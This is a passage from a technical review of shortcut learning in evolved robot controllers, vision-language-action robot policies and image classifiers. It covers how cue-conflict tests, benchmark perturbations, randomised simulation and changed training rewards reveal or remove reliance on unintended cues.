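With the lamp fully on, the slope is about 0.07 for the lamp and 0.1 for the wall, so the map marks the wall more strongly. But switching off the lamp lowers the output by 0.99, while changing the wall from white to black lowers it by only 0.1, so the policy relies mainly on the lamp.

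Maps can also mislead when they mark the right objects. In Delfosse and colleagues' tests, maps for the deep Pong agents highlighted the ball and both paddles. But this kind of agent failed to return the ball once the opponent was hidden, because it was using the opponent's paddle to estimate where the ball was. The maps didn't show this, and a viewer could easily conclude from them that the agents tracked the ball and aimed it past the opponent. The maps were not necessarily wrong, since the ball could have affected the output in some way.

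Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers had used such maps to explain agents trained by reinforcement learning. They found that the explanations were often subjective and that no observation could have proved them wrong. "The agent attends to the ball", for example, cannot be tested if it makes no prediction about behaviour. Using three types of map on Atari games, they turned such claims into hypotheses and tested them by changing the game. They concluded that maps are better for exploring than for explaining.

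Maps can help with the hardest part of testing an image policy, which is thinking of cues to test. In CoinRun, maps of the critic highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, which made the wall worth testing. In a later test with a permeable wall, the agent did not stop at it. Maps are most useful when they repeatedly highlight something that is not on the list of candidate cues, such as a reflection or a label in a corner of the image.

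The experimenter then has to turn the marked region into a prediction. If the policy seems to use a reflection on the left of a table, moving the reflection to the right should move the robot's reach to the right. As a control, the experimenter can move an unmarked patch of the same size and brightness. If both changes disrupt the robot equally, the test gives no evidence that the policy relies on the reflection more than on the patch. Unmarked objects should also remain candidate cues, since the lamp example shows that a policy can rely strongly on something the map marks only weakly.

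### Robot policies that follow the viewpoint

Vision-language-action models are robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. The instruction is an intended cue because it specifies the task. But if the scene already reveals the task, a policy can do well in training without using the instruction.

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot recordings from many laboratories. In a simulated scene, they gave the policies the instruction "put the spoon on the towel", a task from one part of the collection. All three could still act, but they consistently picked up a Coke can instead, a task found only in another part of the collection.

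Xing and colleagues attribute this to the way laboratories collect data. Each tends to record a few tasks with its own cameras, tables and backgrounds, so the look of a scene indicates which tasks are likely. They measure such a link with an index based on Shannon entropy. Let $u$ be the task and $v$ the viewpoint. For two equally large datasets that share no tasks and no viewpoints, and in which task and viewpoint are independent within each dataset, the index is

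$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)} = \frac{4}{C+4}$$

where $I(u,v)$ is the information that each variable gives about the other, and $C$ is the sum of four entropies in bits, for the tasks and the viewpoints in each dataset. If each dataset has one task and one viewpoint, $C$ is 0 and the index is 1, so the viewpoint fully determines the task. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints, $C$ is 8 and the index falls to about 0.33.

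The lower value can be falsely reassuring. The viewpoint still always identifies the dataset a recording came from, so a policy can use it to rule out four of the eight tasks and use the words only to choose among the remaining four. An audit of a large collection should therefore also check how well the image alone predicts the instruction.

Xing and colleagues tested the viewpoint more directly on a physical arm. They took π0, a policy already trained on a large amount of robot data, and trained it further on two sets of demonstrations, each pairing a different camera viewpoint with a different instruction. They then swapped the pairings, so that the viewpoint indicated one task and the instruction the other. The policy's success rate on the instructed task was only 0.2, and observers gave it a score of 0.6 for doing the task that matched the viewpoint. After further training that included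 a third object seen from both viewpoints, the success rate in the swapped pairings was 0.75.

This cue-conflict test is more informative than the one with the spoon and the coke can because Xing and colleagues knew which cue they had tied to the task. They say they have not identified the specific visual cues used by the policies trained on the full collection. The viewpoint, the table or the background could each have led those policies to the can. Changing these one at a time, with both objects in reach, would help show which of them the policies relied on.

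### Changing the words and the scene

LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks for such policies, in which a robot arm picks up, moves or operates household objects. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks use the same instructions, objects and surroundings as its training tasks, with only small changes in where the objects start. A policy can therefore score over 90% by repeating the movements it learned for each scene.

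Zhou and colleagues changed a task in which the arm has to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket:

| Change | What the policy did |
|---|---|
| Put a can of alphabet soup in place of the dressing | Grasped the soup |
| Took the dressing away | Reached for the place where it usually stood |
| Replaced the instruction with meaningless letters | Made nearly the same movements as before |

The grasp at the soup is weak evidence on its own, because the instruction named an object that was not there, so the policy had no correct action. Reaching for an empty place is better evidence that the policy relied on the object's usual position. The test with meaningless letters shows that the scene was enough to produce the movement. It does not show that the policy ignores meaningful words, since the policy might rely on the scene only when the words are uninformative.

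Moving the objects gave clearer results. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero once objects were moved more than 0.2 simulator units, and that of a newer policy, π0.5, fell to zero at roughly 0.4 units. The arm tended to move towards the object's old position, which is the specific error expected from a policy that relies on position. When Zhou and colleagues changed positions in one group of tasks, π0.5 still succeeded in 38% of trials, while OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded.

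*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger comparison of ten policies under seven kinds of change. The table gives the success rates of six of the policies, in per cent.

| Policy | No change | Instruction reworded | Object layout | Background | Camera viewpoint | Arm's starting pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 26.8 | 31.6 | 25.3 | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 81.5 | 77.1 | 92.4 | 59.7 | 37.2 |
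| π0 | 94.2 | 61.0 | 70.4 | 78.5 | 15.8 | 6.6 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 63.3 | 70.3 | 67.7 | 66.4 | 24.8 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 71.8 | 34.3 | 80.0 | 4.3 | 50.3 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 80.1 | 76.5 | 90.4 | 58.3 | 36.7 |

The largest drops are not necessarily the best evidence of shortcuts. When the camera moves, the same place in the image corresponds to a different place on the table, so a policy that looks at the correct object can still reach in the wrong direction. The small drops for some policies when the background changed are easier to interpret. Those policies probably did not rely much on the background.

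The layout score combines two changes, which Fei and colleagues also measured separately. Adding distracting objects lowered the success of five of the policies only slightly, while moving the target lowered success considerably. This suggests that the policies could pick out the familiar arrangement among other objects but depended on the target being near its usual place. This is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' tests, in which policies reached towards old positions.

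Fei and colleagues also replaced camera images with black frames. When every view was black, success fell to nearly zero. When only the main camera's view was black and the camera on the arm's wrist still worked, three policies succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of trials. The wrist camera can therefore act as a partial backup, which helps explain why some policies did well when the lighting changed. A test that edits only the main camera's view could miss a cue that the wrist camera still provides.

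A policy that scores highly with reworded instructions may understand the new wording, or it may not use the words at all. To find out which, Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction. Its success hardly changed on a group of tasks that involves moving different objects. It fell substantially only on the group with long tasks, where the policy seems to need the words more.

They then kept the scene and named a different object in it, for example the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup. Success fell to nearly zero, and in the trials they inspected, the policy still tended to go for the original object. This test is much better evidence than the blank instruction because it puts the scene and the instruction in conflict. The success rate alone would not have shown which one the policy followed, since a policy that followed the words but could not grasp the new object would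 also have scored zero.

### Newer policies on the same tests

Robot policies have since become more robust to some of these changes. *ΔWAM* (October 2026) reports 98.2% success on the original tasks and 96.2% when the arm starts in a different pose, compared with 6.6% for π0 in that test. Its success rate is 91.2% with reworded instructions but only 58.4% with a changed layout, which is lower than that of several 2025 policies.

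Another method from the same month, in *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), raised the success rate from 80.2% to 88.4% when the camera viewpoint changed and from 77.5% to 88.3% when the images were noisy. It gained less than half a percentage point when the instructions were reworded or the starting pose changed. A better overall score can therefore come entirely from gains on tests that have little to do with whether the policy follows instructions.

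The training data also affect how to interpret a score. *MemoryVLA++* (2026) averages 73.1% on LIBERO-Plus after training only on the original tasks, and 82.7% when the training includes examples of the changes. The second figure shows that the policy can learn to handle these changes, but it is weaker evidence about changes absent from the training data. Both figures are probably slightly too high because the researchers tested the policy at several points in training and reported the best result.

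*Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that changing the layout still lowered success by 21.3 points, to 67.3%, for a policy designed to separate understanding the instruction from moving the arm. The paper attributes the drop to the arm-moving part's limited ability to adapt to new object positions. On the same benchmark, it lists π0.5 at 84.6% across all the changes.

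In this design, a planner rewrites each instruction before sending it to the part that moves the arm, so that part never receives the unusual wording. A good score on reworded instructions is therefore evidence about the planner. To find out whether the arm's movements depend on the words or the scene, an experimenter would have to keep the scene the same and change the planner's output to name another object within reach.

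## Training so that the intended cue is needed

If tests show that a controller relies on a shortcut, its designers can change the training so that the shortcut no longer earns a good score. They can make the confounded cue vary at random, remove the sensor that detects it, or change what the fitness function rewards. None of these changes guarantees that the new controller uses the intended cue, so the designers have to repeat the tests on it.

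A better score cannot replace these tests. At the junction with the sign and the lamp, suppose the lamp is on the correct side in 90% of trials, and a robot follows the lamp but turns away from it by mistake in 13% of trials. The robot turns the correct way in about 80% of trials. If more training removes the mistakes, its score rises to 90%, but it now follows the lamp in every conflict trial instead of 87% of them. A robot that ignores the lamp and reads the sign correctly 85% of the time has a lower overall score, 85%.

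Classifiers with similar scores can also rely on different cues. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, laid textures over photographs of ten kinds of object and trained simple classifiers on the output of fixed, pretrained networks. Two classifiers for the same network got 89.4% and 89.1% of test images right when texture and object were linked as in training, but 72.5% and 3.7% when texture and object conflicted.

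The retest should include the intended cue as well as the old shortcut. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that the usual evaluation mainly confirms that a model avoids a known shortcut, not that it uses meaningful features. At the junction, the experimenter should therefore change the sign without moving the lamp, and also test the other cues from the audit.

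### Varying everything the behaviour should not depend on

*Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) presents the most systematic method for evolved robots. It addresses a problem with simulators, which leave out some features of the real world and include others that don't exist in it. A controller that depends on a feature that exists only in the simulator will probably fail on a real robot.

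Jakobi divides a simulation into a base set and implementation aspects. The base set consists of the interactions between the robot and its surroundings that the behaviour should depend on. The implementation aspects are everything else in the simulation that a controller could use. For example, a real sensor might return a value between 0 and 13 when it points at a dark wall. If the simulator always returns 7, a controller can come to depend on that value. The range belongs to the base set, while the choice of values within it is an implementation aspect.

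The method has three steps:

1. Choose a base set that is sufficient for the behaviour, and model it.
2. Vary every implementation aspect at random from trial to trial, so widely that a controller that depends on any of them cannot score well reliably.
3. Vary the base set aspects slightly from trial to trial as well, so that successful controllers can tolerate errors in the model.

The variation must occur between trials because noise that is always present is itself a cue. In earlier experiments by Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, controllers evolved to use the extra noise in a simulator and then failed on the real robot. An implementation aspect should therefore be noisy in some trials and constant in others.

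The variation also has to be frequent. Suppose a controller fails whenever one aspect takes a particular value. If that value occurs in 10% of trials, a ten-trial evaluation has about a 35% chance of missing the failure ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$). If it occurs in half of the trials, the chance is about 0.1%.

Jakobi says that the hardest part of the second step is identifying the implementation aspects. Too much variation can stop good controllers from evolving. Evolution also can no longer exploit a useful feature of the real world that the designers did not think of.

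### A T-maze made from two corridors

Jakobi first tested the method on a Khepera robot in his T-maze, where a light before the junction indicates the correct turn. The robot's infrared sensors reach only about 8 cm, so almost everywhere in the maze they respond as they would in an endless straight corridor. The simulation therefore used two separate corridors instead of a T-maze. When the virtual robot reached the end of the first, the program turned it through 90 degrees and put it in the middle of the second, facing the wall.

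In a real maze, the first corridor opens behind the robot at this point, but the simulated robot had a solid wall behind it. The program made the sensor readings from this part of the wall unreliable and varied several other features:

| Feature | Values across trials |
|---|---|
| Side of the light | Left or right |
| Width of the corridors | 13 to 23 cm |
| Starting direction | Up to 22.5 degrees either side of straight ahead |
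| Length of the lit section | 2 to 12 cm |
| Length of the first corridor | 40 to 60 cm |
| Readings from the wall behind the robot at the junction | High, low or random |

For the third step, the program also changed the robot's steering bias and the response of its infrared sensors from trial to trial. The controllers were recurrent networks, usually with ten neurons. Each controller ran ten trials and in each one scored points for the distance it travelled, plus a bonus of 100 for the correct turn. Reliable controllers evolved in about 1,000 generations, which took around four hours on a workstation. The same evaluations on a real robot would have taken more than 17 months.

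Jakobi then ran one controller on a real Khepera in 60 consecutive trials, 20 in each of three corridor widths, and the robot turned the correct way every time. This result implies an underlying success rate of at least about 95%, at the 95% confidence level. The narrowest corridor was 11 cm wide, which is outside the range used in the simulation.

The jump between corridors also prevented the robot from using its position near the left or right wall as an external memory. It could not sense in the second corridor which wall it had kept to in the first, because an endless corridor looks the same all along its length. Its heading could still have carried the information, but in some of the real trials the robot had to turn more than 90 degrees to enter the correct arm, so it cannot always have been pointing towards that side beforehand. Internal state is therefore the likely explanation, and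 resetting the network just before the junction would test this directly.

### Triangle and square under flashing lights

In the second task, the Sussex gantry robot had to approach a white triangle and avoid a white square. According to Jakobi, the earlier controllers for this task were about 80% reliable under suitable lighting, but failed completely when the researchers hung up lamps that switched on and off at different frequencies.

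The simulation modelled very little of this lighting. A pixel that fell on a black wall returned a brightness between 0 and 13, and one that fell on either shape returned 14 or 15. Within these ranges, the values changed over time, changed as the robot turned, or stayed constant, depending on the trial. Pixels that fell on the floor or ceiling could return anything from 0 to 15, so a controller could not depend on them.

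The triangle was on the left in half the trials and on the right in the rest. To allow for the gantry's warped mirror and uneven motors, the program also shifted the camera angle, moved the corners of the shapes sideways by up to 5 cm, and varied the robot's momentum.

After nearly 6,000 generations, which took about 12 hours of computing, Jakobi tested a controller on the real gantry under the disco lights. It reached the triangle in 98 of 100 trials with the triangle on the right and 97 of 100 with it on the left. In one of the five failures, his own body was blocking the lamps. In three others, the robot missed the triangle on its first turn and ran out of time.

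These results are strong evidence that the controller did not need any particular lighting, but weaker evidence that randomisation alone caused the difference from the earlier controllers. Jakobi replaced both the type of network and the genetic algorithm after the old ones produced no reliable controllers in the new simulation. The real trials also used the same four starting positions as the simulation.

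Randomisation doesn't separate cues that remain linked within the base set. The triangle still had about half the white area of the square in most trials, so designers who want the controller to rely on shape have to vary the area too.

### How often the cues must disagree

Full randomisation is not always possible, so designers need to know whether partial disagreement helps. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in a language model with 7 billion parameters that could search the web or run Python code. They trained it by reinforcement learning on 500 factual questions, which benefit from a search, and 500 maths problems, which do not. In the basic experiment, every factual question but no maths problem ended with an instruction about how to mark the final answer.

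The researchers then gave the trained model maths problems with and without the instruction. On the harder of two sets, it searched the web in 23.4% of cases with the instruction and 1.7% without, a difference of 21.7 percentage points. They repeated the training with weaker links between the instruction and factual questions:

| Share of training examples with the instruction that called for a search | Extra searches, harder maths | Extra searches, school maths |
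|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 points | 9.5 points |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The shortcut mostly disappeared somewhere between 80% and 70%. Yang and colleagues ran each condition only once, so the exact point of the drop is uncertain, and they leave open whether it would be the same for other cues or longer training.

A percentage of agreement also means different things in different tasks. Park and colleagues measure a cue by the information it gives about the answer. For $K$ equally common answers and a cue that matches the answer with probability $p$, this is

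$$I = \log_2 K - h(p) - (1-p)\log_2(K-1)$$

where $h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether the cue matches.

With two possible answers, a cue that matches the correct answer in 75% of examples supplies about 0.19 of the 1 bit needed to identify it. With ten possible answers, it supplies about 1.72 of 3.32 bits, or just over half. A match-rate threshold from one task is therefore a poor guide to another.

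In the tests with ten kinds of object, classifiers trained on images where texture always matched the object averaged 11.4% accuracy on conflict images. The average rose to 44.9% when texture matched in 75% of the training images, and to 56.9% when it matched only by chance. But the classifiers trained with chance matches averaged only 57.9% on ordinary test images, compared with 100% for those trained with perfect matches. Breaking the link between texture and object during training removes a cue that would have improved accuracy wherever the link still holds.

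A cue test early in training may find no shortcut simply because the controller can't yet do the task. Yang and colleagues found shortcuts to web search, which the model learned to use well. They found no similar effect when maths problems came with cues that resembled computer code, but the model made little progress on those problems during training.

### More varied robot demonstrations

For robot policies that learn from demonstrations, breaking the link to an unintended cue usually means collecting or generating different data. In the real-arm experiment by Xing and colleagues, adding demonstrations of a third object from both viewpoints made the score for doing the task that matched the viewpoint fall from 0.6 to 0.

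Xing and colleagues also tried a remedy that needed no new demonstrations. A program generated an image of each recorded scene from the other camera's viewpoint. The shortcut score fell to 0.15, and success on the instructed task rose from 0.2 to 0.55, compared with 0.75 for the third object. Generated images can contain errors, and the team has not shown that the approach works on very large collections.

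More varied training data does not help if the variation is tied to the task. In a simulated experiment, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave every task its own viewpoint. The policy they tested then never succeeded on new combinations of viewpoint and task, because the viewpoint alone now identified the task. Designers should record each task from several viewpoints and use each viewpoint for several tasks.

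In other simulated experiments, policies stopped using the shortcut before they learned to do the task correctly. The success rate was still zero at that stage, so the improvement was visible only in a measure of which task the robot attempted.

### Removing a sensor or adding noise

Removing the confounded sensor is simpler if the robot can do without it. *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025) found that robot policies given camera images and readings of the robot's own pose relied too much on the pose readings and overfitted to the movements in their training data. Removing those readings raised average success in real-world tasks from 0% to 85% when heights changed and from 6% to 64% when horizontal positions changed.

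The policies without pose readings needed to see everything relevant to the task, which two wide-angle wrist cameras made possible. Their commands also had to describe movements relative to the gripper's current position. A policy may still get the removed cue through another channel. For instance, if the wrist cameras always show the same table edge, it could work out the arm's position from that.

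Making a sensor worse can change which cue is better to follow without removing any cue. If the lamp at the junction is right in 80% of trials and camera noise lowers sign-reading accuracy from 85% to 75%, following the lamp becomes the better strategy.

Image classifiers show the same effect. Park and colleagues degraded the training images but kept texture perfectly predictive of the object. Accuracy on conflict images averaged 5.6%, lower than the 11.4% after training on clear images with the same perfect link. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) used images of digits whose colour predicted their class, and found that random noise in the images increased the network's bias towards colour (*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*).

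### Changing what earns a good score

The designers can also leave the trials alone and change how they score them. A new fitness function was enough in the lamp-circling task of Tuci and colleagues to produce controllers that coped with unfamiliar conditions. At the junction, the designers could give extra weight $w$ to each trial in which the lamp is on the wrong side. A robot that follows the lamp then scores

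$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.1w}$$

while one that reads the sign still scores 0.85 on average. The sign-reader does better once $w$ exceeds about 1.6. This costs no new trials, but the designers must already know about the lamp, and the result depends more heavily on a small number of trials. If the lamp is never on the wrong side, no weight can help.

Another option is to penalise use of a cue or tool where the task doesn't need it. Yang and colleagues had a second language model judge whether each tool call was necessary, and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary one:

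$$r = r_{\text{task}} - 0.5\,n$$

Here $r_{\text{task}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $n$ is the number of unnecessary calls. With this reward, the 21.7-point difference in searches on harder maths fell to zero. The study's largest difference, 39.2 points on school maths, also fell to zero. It came from a tag resembling a label in a web index. Accuracy on the harder problems with the answer instruction rose from 48.8% to 55.2%.

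These comparisons used maths problems, on which the model should never search, so they cannot show whether it still searched often enough when a question required it. Training will also discourage useful calls if the judge systematically mistakes them for unnecessary ones.

A judge can inspect a web search because it is a separate event, but a robot that steers by a lamp uses it continuously. The designers could instead penalise the robot's reliance on the lamp with a fitness of $F = S - \lambda R_{\text{lamp}}$, where $S$ is the ordinary score, $R_{\text{lamp}}$ is the average change in motor commands when only the lamp reading changes, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $\lambda$ is too large, a robot that barely moves can get the highest fitness, because its commands hardly change when the lamp reading changes.

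*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) uses a similar penalty for image classifiers and shows how it can fail. The training compares each photograph of a bird with an edited version that should differ only in an irrelevant cue, such as the background. When 10% of the edits wrongly replaced the bird with one of the other class, accuracy on the most difficult combination of cues was 85.9% with the penalty and 96.9% without it. The penalty made the wrong edits more harmful because it rewarded the classifier for giving the same answer for birds of different classes.

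### When another shortcut remains

Removing one shortcut can make errors from another more common. Suppose a controller adds up three cues, with weights of 1 for the sign, 2 for the lamp and 2.5 for a stripe on the wall. If only the stripe is on the wrong side, the total for the correct turn is $1 + 2 - 2.5 = 0.5$, so the robot turns correctly. After the designers randomise the lamp and retrain, the lamp's weight is zero. The same arrangement now gives a total of $1 - 2.5 = -1.5$, so the robot turns the wrong way, although the stripe's weight has not changed.

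Alavi proves that a simple linear classifier follows this additive rule and finds the same pattern in photographs of birds. The background matched the type of bird in 95% of training images, and a watermark matched it in 90%. After training with random backgrounds, accuracy on images where only the watermark was misleading fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. After training with random watermarks, accuracy on images where only the background was misleading fell from 91.9% to 86.2%.

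Each change still raised accuracy on the most difficult combination of cues, from 66.5% to 93.4% with random backgrounds and to 85.8% with random watermarks. Using both raised it to 98.2%. The linear model gets every combination right once the intended cue's weight exceeds the combined weight of the remaining shortcuts, so the designers need not remove every shortcut. At the junction, removing the lamp and the stripe would suffice even if a third shortcut with a weight of 0.5 remained.

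A retest can miss a shortcut when other shortcuts lead to the same answer. Alavi trained classifiers on images with eight shortcuts and changed one shortcut at a time. Counting only changed answers revealed no shortcuts in three of five runs, because the other seven shortcuts were enough to keep the answer the same. Measuring how far the classifier's output moved revealed all eight. With a robot, the experimenter should record the motor commands as well as the final turn.

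### What carries over to robots

The work on image classifiers suggests that a remedy may not last through later training. Park and colleagues trained complete networks on images whose textures matched the object at different rates, then continued training on images whose textures always matched. Before this second stage, networks trained with chance matches classified 30.5% of conflict images correctly, and those trained with 75% matches classified 8.8% correctly. After one pass through the images with perfect matches, these figures fell to 4.7% and 0.2%, and after 48 passes both were zero.

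A similar risk exists for robots. In the experiment by Xing and colleagues, π0 learned the viewpoint shortcut during further training, despite extensive earlier training. Anyone who adapts a general policy to a new workplace should therefore vary the cues in the new data, then repeat the tests.

The percentages are much less likely to carry over. The language model already associated web labels with searching, which seems to have strengthened its shortcut. When Yang and colleagues paired code-like cues with the factual questions, the cues increased searches on maths problems by at most 3.5 points. A small network evolved from random weights has no such associations, though a robot policy built on a language model may well have them.

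Unlike a classifier of still images, a robot can also create cues by moving. For example, it can move to one wall after it passes a light and use that position as a memory of the light. Random starting positions do not prevent this, so designers have to change the robot's position during the trial, as Carvalho and Nolfi did with random shifts and Jakobi did with the jump between two corridors.
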